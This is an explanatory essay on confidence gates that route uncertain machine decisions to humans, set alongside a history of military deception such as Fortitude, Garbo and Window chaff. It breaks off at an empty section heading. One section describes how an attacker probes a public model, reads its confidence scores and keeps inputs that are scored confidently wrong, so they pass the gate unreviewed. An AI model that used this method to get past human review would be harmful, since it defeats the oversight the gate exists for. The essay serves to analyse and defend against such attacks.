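# Confidence gating against adversaries who deceive

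## What a confidence gate does and what it assumes

A confidence gate is a rule for dividing work between a machine and a person. The machine answers every case and gives each answer a confidence score, which estimates how likely it is to be right. If the score reaches a preset threshold, the machine acts on the answer without human review. Otherwise, the case goes to a person. Versions of the rule appear in payment software, medical audit and robotics. Their designers mostly had accidental errors in mind, such as those caused by blurry images, odd phrasings or rare cases. An opponent who profits from a wrong answer poses a different problem, because they can try to manipulate the score.

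An air-defence radar picks up an object, and a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of categories) labels the track "hostile" with a confidence of 0.93. If the threshold is 0.90, the system sends the track straight to the weapons queue, but if the threshold is 0.95, an operator looks at it first. Whether a human sees the track at all depends on this score, so it matters how the classifier computes it.

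### Where the 0.93 comes from

A neural-network classifier first computes a raw score for each category on its list. Raw scores can be any size, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities: it raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total. With K categories and raw scores z(1) to z(K), the probability of category k is

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))]

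Say the radar classifier has three categories and produces 4.0 for hostile, 1.0 for friendly and 0.3 for neutral. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1.4. Dividing each by their sum gives 0.93 for hostile, 0.05 for friendly and 0.02 for neutral. The confidence score is usually the largest of these.

Softmax depends only on the differences between the raw scores, so subtracting ten from all three leaves the output at 0.93. A track that looks like nothing in the training data can therefore be classified as hostile with as much confidence as a textbook bomber, as long as it looks somewhat more like a bomber than like anything else on the list. The probabilities over the listed categories must add up to one, so the model cannot assign any probability to "none of these" unless somebody has added it to the list.

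Typed decision models, a newer kind of product, use the same arithmetic. They return a probability for each option the caller supplies and write no text. The best known is Jev, which TypeSafe AI released in September 2026. Jev's internals are not public, but *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) describes several open counterparts that restrict a language model's softmax to the allowed answers.

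### The rule and its bookkeeping

Write s(x) for the confidence score on input x, and t for the threshold. The gate is then one line:

act on the answer if s(x) ≥ t; otherwise send x to a human.

Two quantities describe how a gate performs. Coverage is the share of cases that pass, and selective risk is the share of wrong answers among those that pass:

coverage: C(t) = P( s(X) ≥ t )

selective risk: R(t) = P( answer wrong | s(X) ≥ t )

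*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) describes selective risk as the risk of a "silent" failure. The description fits because nobody looks at a passed case again, so the error goes unnoticed. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) gives the usual design goal as maximizing coverage while holding risk to a target.

Calibration is a separate property. A model is calibrated if, for every value p,

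P( answer right | s(X) = p ) = p

so that of all the tracks marked 0.93, 93 in 100 are what the label says. The standard yardstick is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. Zero is perfect.

A model can be well calibrated and still be useless for gating. If it is right 70% of the time and always reports a confidence of 0.70, it is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold separates its good answers from its bad ones. A gate needs confidence scores that vary, with the errors concentrated among the lowest scores. *Beveridge* (2026), which presents a family of open decision models, reports that five general-purpose language models each gave the same maximal confidence to between 23% and 67% of their answers. A gate has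 to pass or hold all answers with the same score together. None of these groups was 95% correct, so the five models could not automate any decisions at a 95% accuracy target. The best Beveridge model could automate 76% of the decisions, and Jev could automate 59%.

The theory goes back to C. K. Chow, who worked out the optimal rule in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer carries a loss of 1 and handing the case over carries a loss of k. If the top category has probability p, the expected loss from acting is 1 − p, so the machine should act exactly when p > 1 − k. If a review is a fifth as bad as an error, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact value of p then doesn't matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. This also helps an attacker, who only needs to push p above the threshold. According to *A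 Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026), Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener later grounded the subject in learning theory, and Yonatan Geifman and El-Yaniv extended it to deep networks with a bound on selective risk that holds with high probability.

Chow's rule is optimal only if p is the true probability for the cases that actually arrive.

### Why gates are attractive, and who uses them

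Chow's k is the cost of having a person review a decision, which is far higher than the cost of having a machine make one. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) sent Jev 346,009 requests in a little over five hours for US$9.15. A person who spent thirty seconds on each would need about 2,900 hours. Nobody is going to review them all, and a gate offers a principled way to choose which ones a person reviews.

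Clinical audit is one use under trial. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, had AI agents read patient records and answer questions such as whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent returned a verdict and a stated confidence, and the gate accepted the verdict or escalated it to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is

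coverage × accuracy of accepted cases + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of reviewed cases

Two of the agents, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to qualify at a 76% reliability target, GPT-5.4 needed humans to review 39.2% of its cases, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6%. These figures assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time; no clinician reviewed the escalated cases.

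*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a banking example from TypeSafe's own documentation for Jev, in which the service defers to a reviewer when confidence is below 0.5 and executes a transfer approval when it is above 0.9. The paper also examines Agentgateway, software that screens traffic to AI systems and blocks a prompt or response when Jev's score for it passes a threshold. That design has no human reviewer, which seems to be fairly common. Tang and Zheng read 28 early papers on typed decision models and found that low-confidence cases often went to a stronger model instead of a human. Many of the papers did not report where such cases went.

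### When gates catch ordinary errors

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy among accepted cases if and only if there is no "inversion zone". An inversion zone is a band of confidence whose answers are right more often than the answers above it. The cases that pass a low threshold are those that also pass a higher one, plus the band in between, so their accuracy is a weighted average of the two groups. Raising the threshold removes the band, which raises accuracy if the band is less accurate than the cases above it and lowers accuracy if it is more accurate.

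A stronger condition, rank alignment, is sufficient and easier to test. It requires that a case with higher confidence than another be at least as likely to be right. Doku acknowledges that none of this is deep, and that the conditions amount to confidence meaning what it should. The paper is more useful on why the conditions fail. Doku distinguishes uncertainty caused by missing data (a new user, a rare diagnosis) from uncertainty caused by changed context (tastes move, policies change), and expects gates to cope with the first and struggle with the second.

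The evidence for the good case is fairly convincing. On 10,000 hospital encounters that a model had to sort into care pathways, the model alone was right only 34.8% of the time. The cases the gate accepted were 86.4% correct at a threshold of 0.6 and 98.6% correct at 0.95, with no inversions. So a gate can select trustworthy answers from a poor model, but it did so here by rejecting nearly all the cases. It accepted 8% of them at the 0.6 threshold and 0.9% at 0.95.

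Doku studied changed context by training a model on earlier film ratings and testing it on later ones. Confidence was a count of how many past ratings the user and the film had. Withholding the least confident tenth of predictions reduced the typical error slightly, from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points, but withholding a quarter raised it to 1.035, worse than having no gate. Doku's explanation is that old counts don't show whose preferences have since changed. Refitting the thresholds on recent data did not help because the ranking itself was wrong, so the gate discarded good predictions and kept bad ones. This is one dataset and a crude confidence signal, and measuring disagreement among five separately trained models instead removed most of the problem.

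Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, studied how accurate a model has to be before gating it is worthwhile. Their classifiers recognise human activities from video and wearable sensors, and a robot either acts on the label or falls back to a safe behaviour. They trained the same design on increasing amounts of data to find the accuracy at which confidence starts to reliably rank correct labels above wrong ones. This threshold was about 33% on one benchmark, 58% on another and 70% on the third, so there is no universal figure. Below the threshold, the ranking was weak and varied between training runs.

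Gaus and colleagues compared seven ways of measuring confidence, from plain softmax scores to ensembles of models. When each method acted on the same share of cases, they agreed on nearly every decision to act or defer. The choice of threshold mattered much more. On one benchmark, the classifier erred 36.5% of the time, and acting only on the most confident tenth of its predictions cut the error to 19.9%. In a simple simulated navigation task, collisions rose from 7% to 35% as the robot acted alone more often.

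Even in the most confident tenth of its answers, which a gate would treat as safe, the classifier was wrong 19.9% of the time, or about one answer in five. It was also more confident on activities held back from training, where its confidence averaged 0.738, than on familiar ones, where it averaged 0.663. The researchers suggest this is likely because the new activities shared visual and motion features with known ones, so the classifier assigned them firmly to the nearest known category. Its softmax output had no "none of these" option, and the high confidence on unseen activities arose without anyone trying to cause it.

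### Calibration belongs to a population

In the formulas for coverage, selective risk and calibration, X is an input drawn at random from some population, so all three depend on the population as well as the model. If the population changes, all three can change even when the model stays the same.

Jev is a good example of this because many groups tested the same version. Deußer and colleagues pooled its multiple-option answers over 22 datasets and found an ECE of 0.028. On a set of banking queries, keeping the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 79.7% to 96.3%, and they concluded that the results support acting on confident answers and routing the rest. On a dataset of emotions in short texts, the same model had an ECE of 0.279, and its more confident half was 73.3% correct. *Just Ask Jev* (2026), which uses the model to detect misbehaviour in AI systems, reports an ECE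 of 0.047 across all its benchmarks pooled and a median of 0.168 within single benchmarks. Jev still ranked cases well within each benchmark, but it was poorly calibrated there because the share of true positives differed between benchmarks. The errors partly cancelled when the benchmarks were pooled.

The error rate above a fixed confidence threshold can vary widely across tasks and models, with large consequences for an operator who relies on one. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) reports that on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, Jev gave a confidence of at least 0.9 to 45.5% of the examples and was wrong on 32.6% of those. In *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions*, Freyer, Glauert and colleagues (2026) found that Jev's error rate at the same cutoff was 1.71% on medical exam questions,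 but that the rate ran as high as 12.77% across 13 decision models.

The usual remedy is to tune the threshold in advance on data from the task itself. This is often a good choice, but it has the same limit. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) mentions a study of another decision model, Laya, in which a frozen gate missed its error target. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* argues more generally that there is little point in perfecting a rule's fine details on one distribution if that distribution will have changed by the time anyone applies the rule.

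### Inputs that respond to the gate

In every case so far, the population differed for reasons unrelated to the gate. Film-goers, for example, did not change their tastes to get past a threshold. Gates rest on the assumption that inputs do not respond to the gate, though people seldom state it. Chatrath and colleagues do state it in their mathematics, where each case is an independent draw from one fixed population of work. That is reasonable for hospital records.

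The assumption that new inputs resemble those used to check calibration fits fraud and war poorly, because an adversary selects or builds inputs that the model gets wrong with high confidence. Hu and colleagues describe how this works against a web service. The attacker writes part of the input, perhaps a support ticket or a note attached to an insurance claim, submits variants through the public interface, reads the confidence scores, and keeps the variants that work. Among those variants, the share of right answers at a score of 0.93 can be zero. The model remains as well calibrated on honest inputs as before, so an audit using only honest data would not reveal the problem. An attack that merely confused the model would lower the score, and the gate would send the case to a human. An attack that raises the score on a wrong answer is more dangerous because it gets past the gate. It is the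 machine counterpart of what writers on military deception call M-deception, which makes the target more certain of a falsehood.

Selective risk, the error rate among the cases a gate passes, can stay low even when most attacks succeed. Suppose a gate receives 10,000 honest inputs and passes 9,500 of them, 95 wrongly, for a selective risk of 1%. Now add 200 hostile inputs, of which 180 pass, all wrongly. The gate has now passed 9,680 cases with 275 errors, so selective risk is 2.8%. That would meet a 3% target, although 90% of the attacks succeeded.

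The natural response is a stricter threshold. The table adds one, and then a stricter one still.

| Threshold | Honest inputs passed (errors) | Hostile inputs passed (all wrong) | Overall selective risk | Attacker's success rate | Cases sent to humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,500 (95) | 180 | 2.8% | 90% | 520 |
| Stricter | 8,000 (40) | 170 | 2.6% | 85% | 2,030 |
| Strictest | 4,000 (10) | 165 | 4.2% | 82.5% | 6,035 |

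The first tightening cuts honest mistakes from 95 to 40. It also nearly quadruples the review queue, and only ten of the 1,510 extra cases are the attacker's. The second tightening makes the accepted answers less reliable as a group, because it removes honest cases while the hostile ones, built to score high, stay in. This is Doku's inversion zone, and here an adversary causes it.

The average hides the attack because it weights the attacker by volume. If h is the hostile share of all inputs and A the attacker's success rate, and if every hostile input that passes is wrong, then

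overall selective risk = [ (1 − h) · C · R + h · A ] / [ (1 − h) · C + h · A ]

where C and R are coverage and selective risk on honest inputs. As h shrinks, the terms with A in them vanish, however large A is. With 20 hostile inputs in place of 200, and the same 90% success rate, overall selective risk at the original threshold would be 1.2%, against 1.0% with no attacker at all. For a spam filter that might be tolerable. For the radar, 18 successes could be the whole raid.

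Real attacks may be less tidy, and an attacker may fall well short of 90%. But the invented figures are plausible. Hu and colleagues found that 23.5% of the decisions a gate with a threshold of 0.8 still executed under their attacks were wrong. An operator cannot get A for a particular system from C, R or the ECE, because all three come from inputs that nobody chose with the gate in mind.

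## How military deception makes commanders certain and wrong

An army can mislead an enemy commander by leaving them unsure what is coming or by making them sure of the wrong thing. Writers on the subject call these A-deception (ambiguity) and M-deception (misdirection). The distinction goes back to *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception* (Daniel, Herbig and colleagues, 1980), a study that the Naval Postgraduate School prepared for the CIA. A CIA research paper of April 1980, *Deception Maxims: Fact and Folklore*, turned the distinction into advice for planners, and Chapter 1 of *FM 90-2*, an older U.S. Army manual on battlefield deception, adopted the paper's maxims.

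A-deception adds false possibilities or obscures true ones, so that the target gives less weight to the right answer. M-deception builds up one wrong answer until the target stops considering the others. A deceiver can do either without lying, by choosing which true facts the target sees.

### A game with two sites

The CIA paper illustrates the difference with a small game. An attacker can strike either of two sites, and the defender has enough troops to guard only one. If the defender has no idea which is coming, the attacker has an even chance of finding the chosen site undefended. Now suppose the attacker makes a third site look like a plausible target. The defender still guards one, so the attacker's chance rises to 2/3. With n plausible sites it is

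P(attacker finds the site undefended) = (n − 1) / n

which approaches certainty as n grows. That is A-deception. M-deception in the same game means persuading the defender to guard one site and then attacking the other, which succeeds every time the persuasion does.

Put a confidence gate in the defender's headquarters, with a threshold of 0.90, and the two methods fare very differently.

| Situation | Defender's confidence in the likeliest site | Attacker's chance if the defender acts on it | What the gate does |
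|---|---|---|---|
| Two sites, no deception | 0.50 | 1/2 | Sends the case to a human |
| A-deception: a third plausible site | 0.33 | 2/3 | Sends the case to a human |
| M-deception: strong evidence for the wrong site | 0.95 | 1 | Acts without review |

The gate stops A-deception and passes M-deception, in the one row where acting is sure to be a mistake.

Stopping A-deception has limited value, because the human who receives the case faces the same three sites. Unless they have other evidence, the attacker's chance of success is still 2/3. Deferral also takes time. The U.S. Army's later field manual, *Army Support to Military Deception* (2019), lists delay and paralysis among the intended effects of ambiguity, so a queue of undecided cases may be what the attacker wanted.

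A deceiver can't keep adding fake attack sites, because the threats have to be plausible both individually and together. Before the invasion of Sicily in 1943, Allied planners dropped several fake threats because they feared the Germans would find so many hard to believe. They also worried that threatening nearly everywhere except Sicily would reveal it as the real target.

### Magruder's principle

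M-deception is harder for the deceiver, who has to make someone confident of a particular falsehood. Deceivers usually make this easier by choosing a falsehood that the target already half believes. This follows what the CIA paper calls Magruder's principle, that it is generally easier to get a target to keep a belief than to change it. John Magruder was a Confederate general in the American Civil War who had to slow a much larger Union army advancing on Richmond. The Union commander, George McClellan, already thought that the Confederates outnumbered him, and Magruder encouraged this belief.

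A deceiver needs fewer false reports when the target already leans toward the false belief. Under Bayes's rule, the odds on a claim after a new report are the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. In an invented example, each report from an agent doubles the odds that an invasion will come at a certain port. A staff that starts out 70% sure of the port has odds of 7 to 3, and two reports raise them to 28 to 3, or just over 90% confidence. A staff that starts out 20% sure has odds of 1 to 4 and needs six such reports to pass 90%. Deceiving the first staff therefore takes a third as many forgeries, which gives the deceiver fewer chances of being caught.

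The staff's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that each report is separate evidence with some connection to the truth. If the enemy wrote them all, they are worthless as evidence, and the right confidence is still 70%.

A deceiver can sometimes create a belief to exploit if the target doesn't already hold one. In February 1942 three German warships, the *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* and *Prinz Eugen*, had to get past British radar to escape from the French port of Brest. Jamming the radar only on the day would have warned the British, so the Germans jammed it at the same time every day. British operators noticed the interference but became confident, wrongly, that the atmosphere was causing it, and the ships got away.

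### Normandy, step by step

The best-documented M-deception protected the Allied landings in Normandy on 6 June 1944. It began with a belief the Germans had formed on their own. Hitler and almost all his senior advisers expected the invasion in the Pas de Calais, which was a sensible guess because the Channel is narrowest there and aircraft based in England could cover the crossing. The Allies knew this from reading German coded messages, a source they called Ultra.

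*What's the context* (2014), on the British government's history blog, describes the plan's general aim as getting the Germans to put their forces where they would interfere least with the invasion, and misleading them about its strength, timing and objectives. Fortitude South, the part of the plan that dealt with Calais, was meant to make the Germans think before the landing that the main attack would come there in late July. After the landing, they were to think that Normandy was a feint to draw their reserves away and that the main attack was still to come.

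*Second World War Deception* (Bacon, 1998), a study by a US Air Force major, describes how the Allies invented an army for the supposed attack on Calais. They called it the First United States Army Group, gave it eleven divisions and 150,000 imaginary troops, placed it in eastern England opposite Calais and put a real general, George Patton, in command. False radio traffic and decoy camps supported the story, and Allied aircraft bombed and photographed the Calais area more than Normandy. The Germans were already inclined to overcount Allied divisions, because a failed deception the year before had left them believing there were 51 in the British Isles when there were 17. In May 1944 they estimated that there were 79 divisions in England, when there were 52.

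Most of this reached Berlin through spies. By the end of 1941, MI5, the British security service, had identified every German agent in Britain, and each had either changed sides or been executed. The leading double agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard whom the British called Garbo. According to HistoryNet, he invented 27 sub-agents, and the Germans paid for them. The British made the double agents credible by letting them report harmless facts that the Germans could check. For instance, before one agent reported that a British warship was sailing to Gibraltar, the British used Ultra to make sure that no submarine could intercept it. German spies in Spain later saw the ship arrive.

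The agents also sent fragments rather than the whole story, and German analysts assembled them into the conclusion the Allies wanted. Bacon thinks this made it more convincing, since people tend to trust conclusions they have worked for.

The Allies could then check which parts of the story the Germans had accepted, because by the end of the war British and American codebreakers were reading between 2,000 and 4,000 German messages a day. Few deceivers have had anything comparable. The nearest equivalent for someone attacking a classifier is an interface that returns its confidence score.

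The false belief survived the landing. Garbo sent the Germans a genuine warning of the invasion, timed to arrive too late to help them, and his standing rose. Within three days the German command had ordered strong reinforcements to Normandy, including the Fifteenth Army from the Calais area. In the early hours of 9 June, Garbo sent a long message warning that the decisive attack would probably still come at Calais. Thames & Hudson's *Garbo* reports that the message reached Hitler and that the Germans halted the move. (Bacon dates Hitler's order to 9 June and its cancellation to the 11th.) The BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* reports that the Allies learned the deception had worked from a decrypted German message passing Garbo's false report to the high command. The Fifteenth Army waited for Patton's invented army group until 25 July.

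By then, a very large army had been fighting in Normandy for seven weeks. The landing should have counted heavily against the Calais theory, but the deception had already convinced the Germans that a feint would come first, so an attack on Normandy fit the theory.

The deception fooled some German commanders less than others. Field Marshal Erwin Rommel, who had faced many British deceptions in North Africa, noticed that German aircraft could easily photograph Patton's supposed army, while the air defences over the rest of southern England were almost impenetrable. He had found a real flaw in the deception, which made the evidence too easy to get, but this did not change the German plan.

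The Allies also used a good deal of A-deception for Normandy. They threatened Norway and the Balkans at the same time, and in the Mediterranean they claimed 39 divisions when they had 18. These threats spread German forces out and kept German commanders uncertain. The Army's older manual describes the early stages as largely A-deception and the final ones as largely M-deception. This seems a reasonable way for an attacker to combine them, because confusion keeps the defender from settling on the truth while he comes to believe the falsehood the attacker prefers.

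### How much did the deception matter?

Historians disagree about how much the deception affected the battle. According to the BBC, the ruse shortened the war. Barbier (2007), in *D-Day Deception*, argues that its operational effect has been exaggerated. As HistoryNet summarises the argument, Allied bombing had damaged the French transport network so badly that the Fifteenth Army probably could not have reached Normandy in time, whatever its orders. The Germans had also expected Calais from the start, so Garbo at best strengthened an existing belief. The publisher's summary of Barbier's book suggests that the Allies could have won in Normandy without the deception.

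The point about transport makes it hard to argue that Garbo saved the invasion. But it bears much more on the outcome of the battle than on whether the Germans were confident and wrong, and their own messages and the cancelled order are evidence that they were. The point about existing beliefs is harder to answer. Under Magruder's principle, a deceiver picks a story that the target would probably have believed anyway, so the better the deceiver chooses, the harder it is to tell afterwards whether the deception did anything.

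### Planted papers and real ones

A deceiver who wants to plant a document has to make the enemy trust it. In North Africa in 1942, the British wanted the Germans to attack the ridge of Alam el Halfa, a natural stronghold about 15 miles behind the Alamein line, but feared they would go around it. Both armies prized British "going maps", which used colours to show how difficult the ground was and how fast vehicles could cross it. The British printed a false one that showed bad ground on the route around the ridge and a passable route straight towards it. They left it in an armoured car for the Germans to capture, and the Germans came straight at Alam el Halfa, over ground that was actually rough.

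According to the U.S. Army's older manual, the map caused this result. Armies usually choose a route for several reasons, so that claim calls for some caution, but the design of the deception is still instructive. The Germans had good reason to trust maps of this type, and they had captured this copy themselves. They also needed to know where their tanks could go, and the map gave them an answer.

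The British did something similar in Operation Mincemeat, before the invasion of Sicily. They left a body off the coast of Spain, made to look like a drowned courier, with a briefcase of papers describing an Allied invasion of Greece. The Spanish authorities passed copies to the Germans, whose intelligence department for the western powers found them "absolutely convincing". Hitler had long suspected that the Allies would come through the Balkans. Mincemeat was part of a wider deception with the same theme, during which the Germans increased their ground forces in the Balkans from eight divisions to 18.

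A very similar find in 1940 had the opposite result. A German aircraft on its way to Cologne got lost and made a forced landing near Malines in Belgium. Belgian police arrested the officers on board but briefly left them alone, and the officers tried to burn the papers they were carrying. The papers survived. They were genuine top-secret plans for attacking Holland and Belgium, but the Belgian authorities decided that they must be a plant, reasoning that the Germans would surely not be so careless with real war plans.

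The Germans believed forged papers in a drowned man's briefcase, and the Belgians disbelieved real papers from a crashed aircraft. Both mistakes were understandable. A commander who accepts every lucky find will eventually accept a forgery, but rejecting them all means throwing away real intelligence too. An operator setting a threshold faces the same trade-off, and general advice to be more suspicious only replaces false acceptances with false rejections. The Belgians would have benefited from a way to check the plans against something the Germans had not carried into the country.

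### Whaley's figures

Famous cases are a poor guide to how often deception works. Barton Whaley, a historian of deception, made the best-known attempt to count, collecting data on 232 military engagements between 1914 and 1973. The 1980 CIA paper analysed each engagement for whether the attacker used deception, whether the deception fit what the enemy already believed, and whether the enemy was surprised.

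| Type of deception | Cases | Cases with surprise | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed to the enemy's existing beliefs | 110 | 106 | 96% |
| Not keyed to existing beliefs | 21 | 17 | 81% |

Overall, surprise followed in about 94% of the cases with deception and about a third of those without. Army and air force writers have relied on these figures ever since. The Army's older manual cites them in support of Magruder's principle, noting that planners designed 84% of deceptions to fit existing beliefs. Bacon treats a 96% success rate almost as a forecast, writing that deceptions will succeed that often when they exploit such beliefs.

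The data can't support such a strong conclusion. Whaley used a convenience sample of cases with enough surviving evidence to study. Deceptions that fooled someone tend to be recorded in memoirs. An attempt that failed because the enemy never noticed it may leave no record, and a historian could easily classify that engagement as "no deception". Both effects would push the success rate up.

The comparison behind Magruder's principle also rests on only eight failures, four in each row of the table. If two of the four failures in the smaller group had been successes, its rate would have been 90%, and the gap would have largely closed. A standard significance test (Fisher's exact test) gives about a 2% probability of a gap at least this large if the true rates were equal. That would be reasonably good evidence if the cases were a random sample, but they are not.

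Commanders with the time, staff and intelligence to mount a deception usually also have the means to keep secrets and plan well. Bacon attributes Allied success to seven factors, including good intelligence, centralised control, secrecy and enough time, all of which would help to surprise an enemy even without deception. Some of the difference between 94% and a third surely comes from these advantages, but nobody can tell how much from these data.

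An enemy who already expects the attack in the wrong place is likely to be surprised whether or not the attacker encourages that belief. The 106 successes therefore include some enemies who had deceived themselves. Isolating the effect of the attacker's deception would require cases in which the enemy held a similar false belief and the attacker did nothing to support it.

An army can surprise its enemy and still lose, and Whaley's figures here measure only surprise. Deceiving a gated system is closer to defeating it, because the system may act as soon as the score passes the threshold, with no later chance to recover.

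The figures support the more modest claim that many competent commanders, with staffs to advise them and every reason to be careful, have been surprised by opponents who manipulated their expectations. The figures do not show how often commanders who felt certain were wrong, which is what the designer of a gate would most like to know. Measuring that would require recording commanders' confidence before battles, including all the times when they were certain and right.

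### Deceptions that failed

The U.S. Army's older manual describes several failed deceptions in detail, which is useful because the success stories can make deception look easy. In 1941 German planners invented an invasion of England, code-named Shark, to hide the build-up for the attack on the Soviet Union. Eight infantry divisions would supposedly land at four places between Folkestone and Worthing. A companion plan, Harpoon, would pretend to draw British forces away from the landing area. German troops held conspicuous exercises, and those who couldn't swim took lessons. But the planners had only five landing barges and ten fishing smacks for the assault force, too few to make the invasion believable.

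In early 1942 the Germans tried to protect a weakly held stretch of the Russian front with false radio messages suggesting that a large force was defending it. The Soviets attacked with superior numbers. They may have seen through the messages, or they may have believed them and brought enough troops to beat the large force they expected. If they believed them, the deception succeeded in misleading the Soviets but led them to attack in greater strength. This risk is why deception planners insist on aiming at what the enemy will do, not only at what the enemy believes.

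Soviet radio deceptions of the same period also did badly. They came about once every two weeks and used radio alone, so the Germans could compare them with aerial photographs and agents' reports. Deception generally gets harder as the target gains channels that the deceiver does not control, an observation named after R. V. Jones, a physicist in British wartime intelligence.

The largest failure on record may be Cockade, the Allied operation of 1943 that left the Germans with their inflated count of divisions. It threatened landings in France and Norway to hold German troops in the west and draw the German air force into battle, but the Germans moved ten divisions out of France during the operation. The story was weak. One of its invasions, at Brest, would have taken place beyond the reach of tactical air support. The Royal Navy refused to risk two battleships as bait, and the US bomber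 commander did not want to divert aircraft from his main campaign. Only eight of the 14 planned commando raids took place, and one party gave up because it could not climb the cliffs.

Even so, Field Marshal Gerd von Rundstedt, the German commander in the west, believed the deception. He thought the Allies would land at Boulogne and was angry at losing the divisions. A deception that most people doubt can still matter if it convinces the person who makes the decision.

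The Norwegian part of the 1944 plan, Fortitude North, may have misled the people running it. The Allies invented an army of 250,000 men in Scotland to make Hitler fear for Norway and keep his troops there. They watched decrypted messages for signs of German divisions leaving. None left, and the deceivers in London took this as proof that the plan was working. According to the Army's older manual, they were mistaken, because Hitler regarded Norway as his "zone of destiny" and would have kept his troops there without the deception.

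Bacon concludes from the same facts that the operation succeeded. He notes that German intelligence judged the threat to Norway credible, and he thinks Hitler's obsession made Hitler readier to believe the story. The two accounts agree that the divisions stayed but disagree about why. The evidence can't settle the matter, because the troops would have stayed under either explanation. By Bayes's rule, the observation should hardly have changed anyone's confidence that the plan had worked, since it was about equally likely either way.

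The deceivers were therefore more certain than their evidence justified, even though they had some of the best intelligence of the war and nobody had deceived them. They took the absence of movement as a sign that their deception had worked, much as the operator of a gate might take a quiet month as evidence that no attack had got through.

### Current doctrine

American forces still teach both kinds of deception, which the Army's 2019 manual calls ambiguity-increasing and ambiguity-decreasing. Ambiguity-decreasing deception is meant to make an enemy decision maker "especially certain and very wrong", so that they end up in the wrong place at the wrong time with the wrong equipment. The older manual used almost the same wording. The 2019 manual also repeats Magruder's principle, with Normandy as the example.

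The 2017 joint manual on deception, which covers all the services, is restricted, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The subject is evidently still current. *After a Decade, the Marine Corps Releases New Deception Doctrine* (2024) reports that the Marines replaced their own 12-year-old manual in the summer of 2024.

The U.S. Army advises deception planners that ambiguity tends to work on indecisive commanders who avoid risk, while false certainty tends to work on strong-minded ones who accept it. A confidence gate resembles the cautious commander when the model's score is below the threshold and the bold one when it is above, so an attacker can choose which to face. The Army adds that false certainty is harder to plan because it requires detailed knowledge of how the enemy gathers information and makes decisions. To create it in a gated classifier, an attacker needs to know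 what the sensors detect, how the model scores it, and where the threshold is.

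## Decoys and false signals aimed at sensors and classifiers

On the night of 24 July 1943, 791 British bombers set out for Hamburg. As they neared Germany, their crews began dropping bundles of metallised paper strips, one bundle a minute. The British code-named the strips Window, now called chaff. Each strip was 27 cm long, half the wavelength of the German radars that directed guns and night fighters. When a radar pulse hits a strip of that length, the strip resonates and sends back a strong echo. On an enemy screen, the result was an echo similar to an aircraft's, according to the RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window*.

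The radars measured only the strength, direction and delay of an echo, so a cloud of paper strips could match a bomber on all three while looking nothing like one. Patton's invented army group had to fit everything the German staff knew about Allied forces. Deceiving an instrument is usually much easier, because the deceiver needs to reproduce only the features it measures.

In Vietnam, American forces dropped electronic detectors along jungle trails to find targets for computer-directed bombers. Communist soldiers got the bombers to attack empty jungle by sending animals down the trails, leaving bags of urine beside the detectors that sensed human odour, and playing recordings of vehicles next to the microphones.

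American doctrine normally treats the enemy's sensors as a way to reach the commander, whose decision is the real target. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025), a study of lessons from Ukraine, allows that a deceiver may target the human mind, the machines people rely on, or both. Above a confidence gate's threshold, the system acts without a commander's decision, so deceiving the sensor and the classifier is enough.

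### Window over Hamburg

Twelve of the 791 bombers, or 1.5%, failed to return from the first raid, compared with an average of 4.7% over the Ruhr in the preceding months. Searchlights wandered across the sky, and German controllers could not guide their fighters. The raids on Hamburg that week killed more than 40,000 civilians.

Window mostly confused the Germans without convincing them of anything in particular. According to History Learning Site, a popular website and not a strong source, the screens at a radar station on Heligoland showed 11,000 bombers. The operators knew that the Allies had far fewer, but this didn't help them find the real aircraft among the echoes. A confidence gate would not have helped much either, because it would have sent thousands of doubtful echoes to people looking at the same screens.

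The British could have used Window more than a year earlier. The Chiefs of Staff approved it in April 1942, then withdrew permission after Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, pointed out that it would also work against the radar in British night fighters. If German bombers copied it, Britain might lose its defence. By October 1942, British scientific intelligence was certain, correctly, that the Germans already understood the principle. The Germans were holding back because they feared that the British would copy them.

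The argument for delay weakened as the German bomber force shrank. Between 1 April and 14 July 1943, Britain lost 858 bombers and Germany 27. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, thought that if both sides had used Window in those months, it might have saved 230 British bombers and 16 German ones. Such estimates were rather generous, and an earlier one, that Window would save about a third of the bombers then being shot down, assumed that German radar would become completely useless. But the imbalance was so large that even a much smaller benefit would have justified using Window. Churchill took responsibility for the decision on 15 July.

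The first night was a poor guide to what followed, as the Germans started adapting within days. On the second big British raid, three nights after the first, controllers stopped directing fighters to individual bombers and instead broadcast a running commentary on the whole stream's position. Later they sent fighters to wherever the chaff was thickest, because the bombers had to be there. The British lost 17 of 787 bombers on the second raid. Over the 33 major raids on Germany from late July to mid-November, the loss rate was 4.1%, not far below the 4.7% of the Ruhr campaign. Window probably still helped, because losses had been rising and many of the later raids went deeper into Germany.

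### Kosovo, where investigators counted the wrecks

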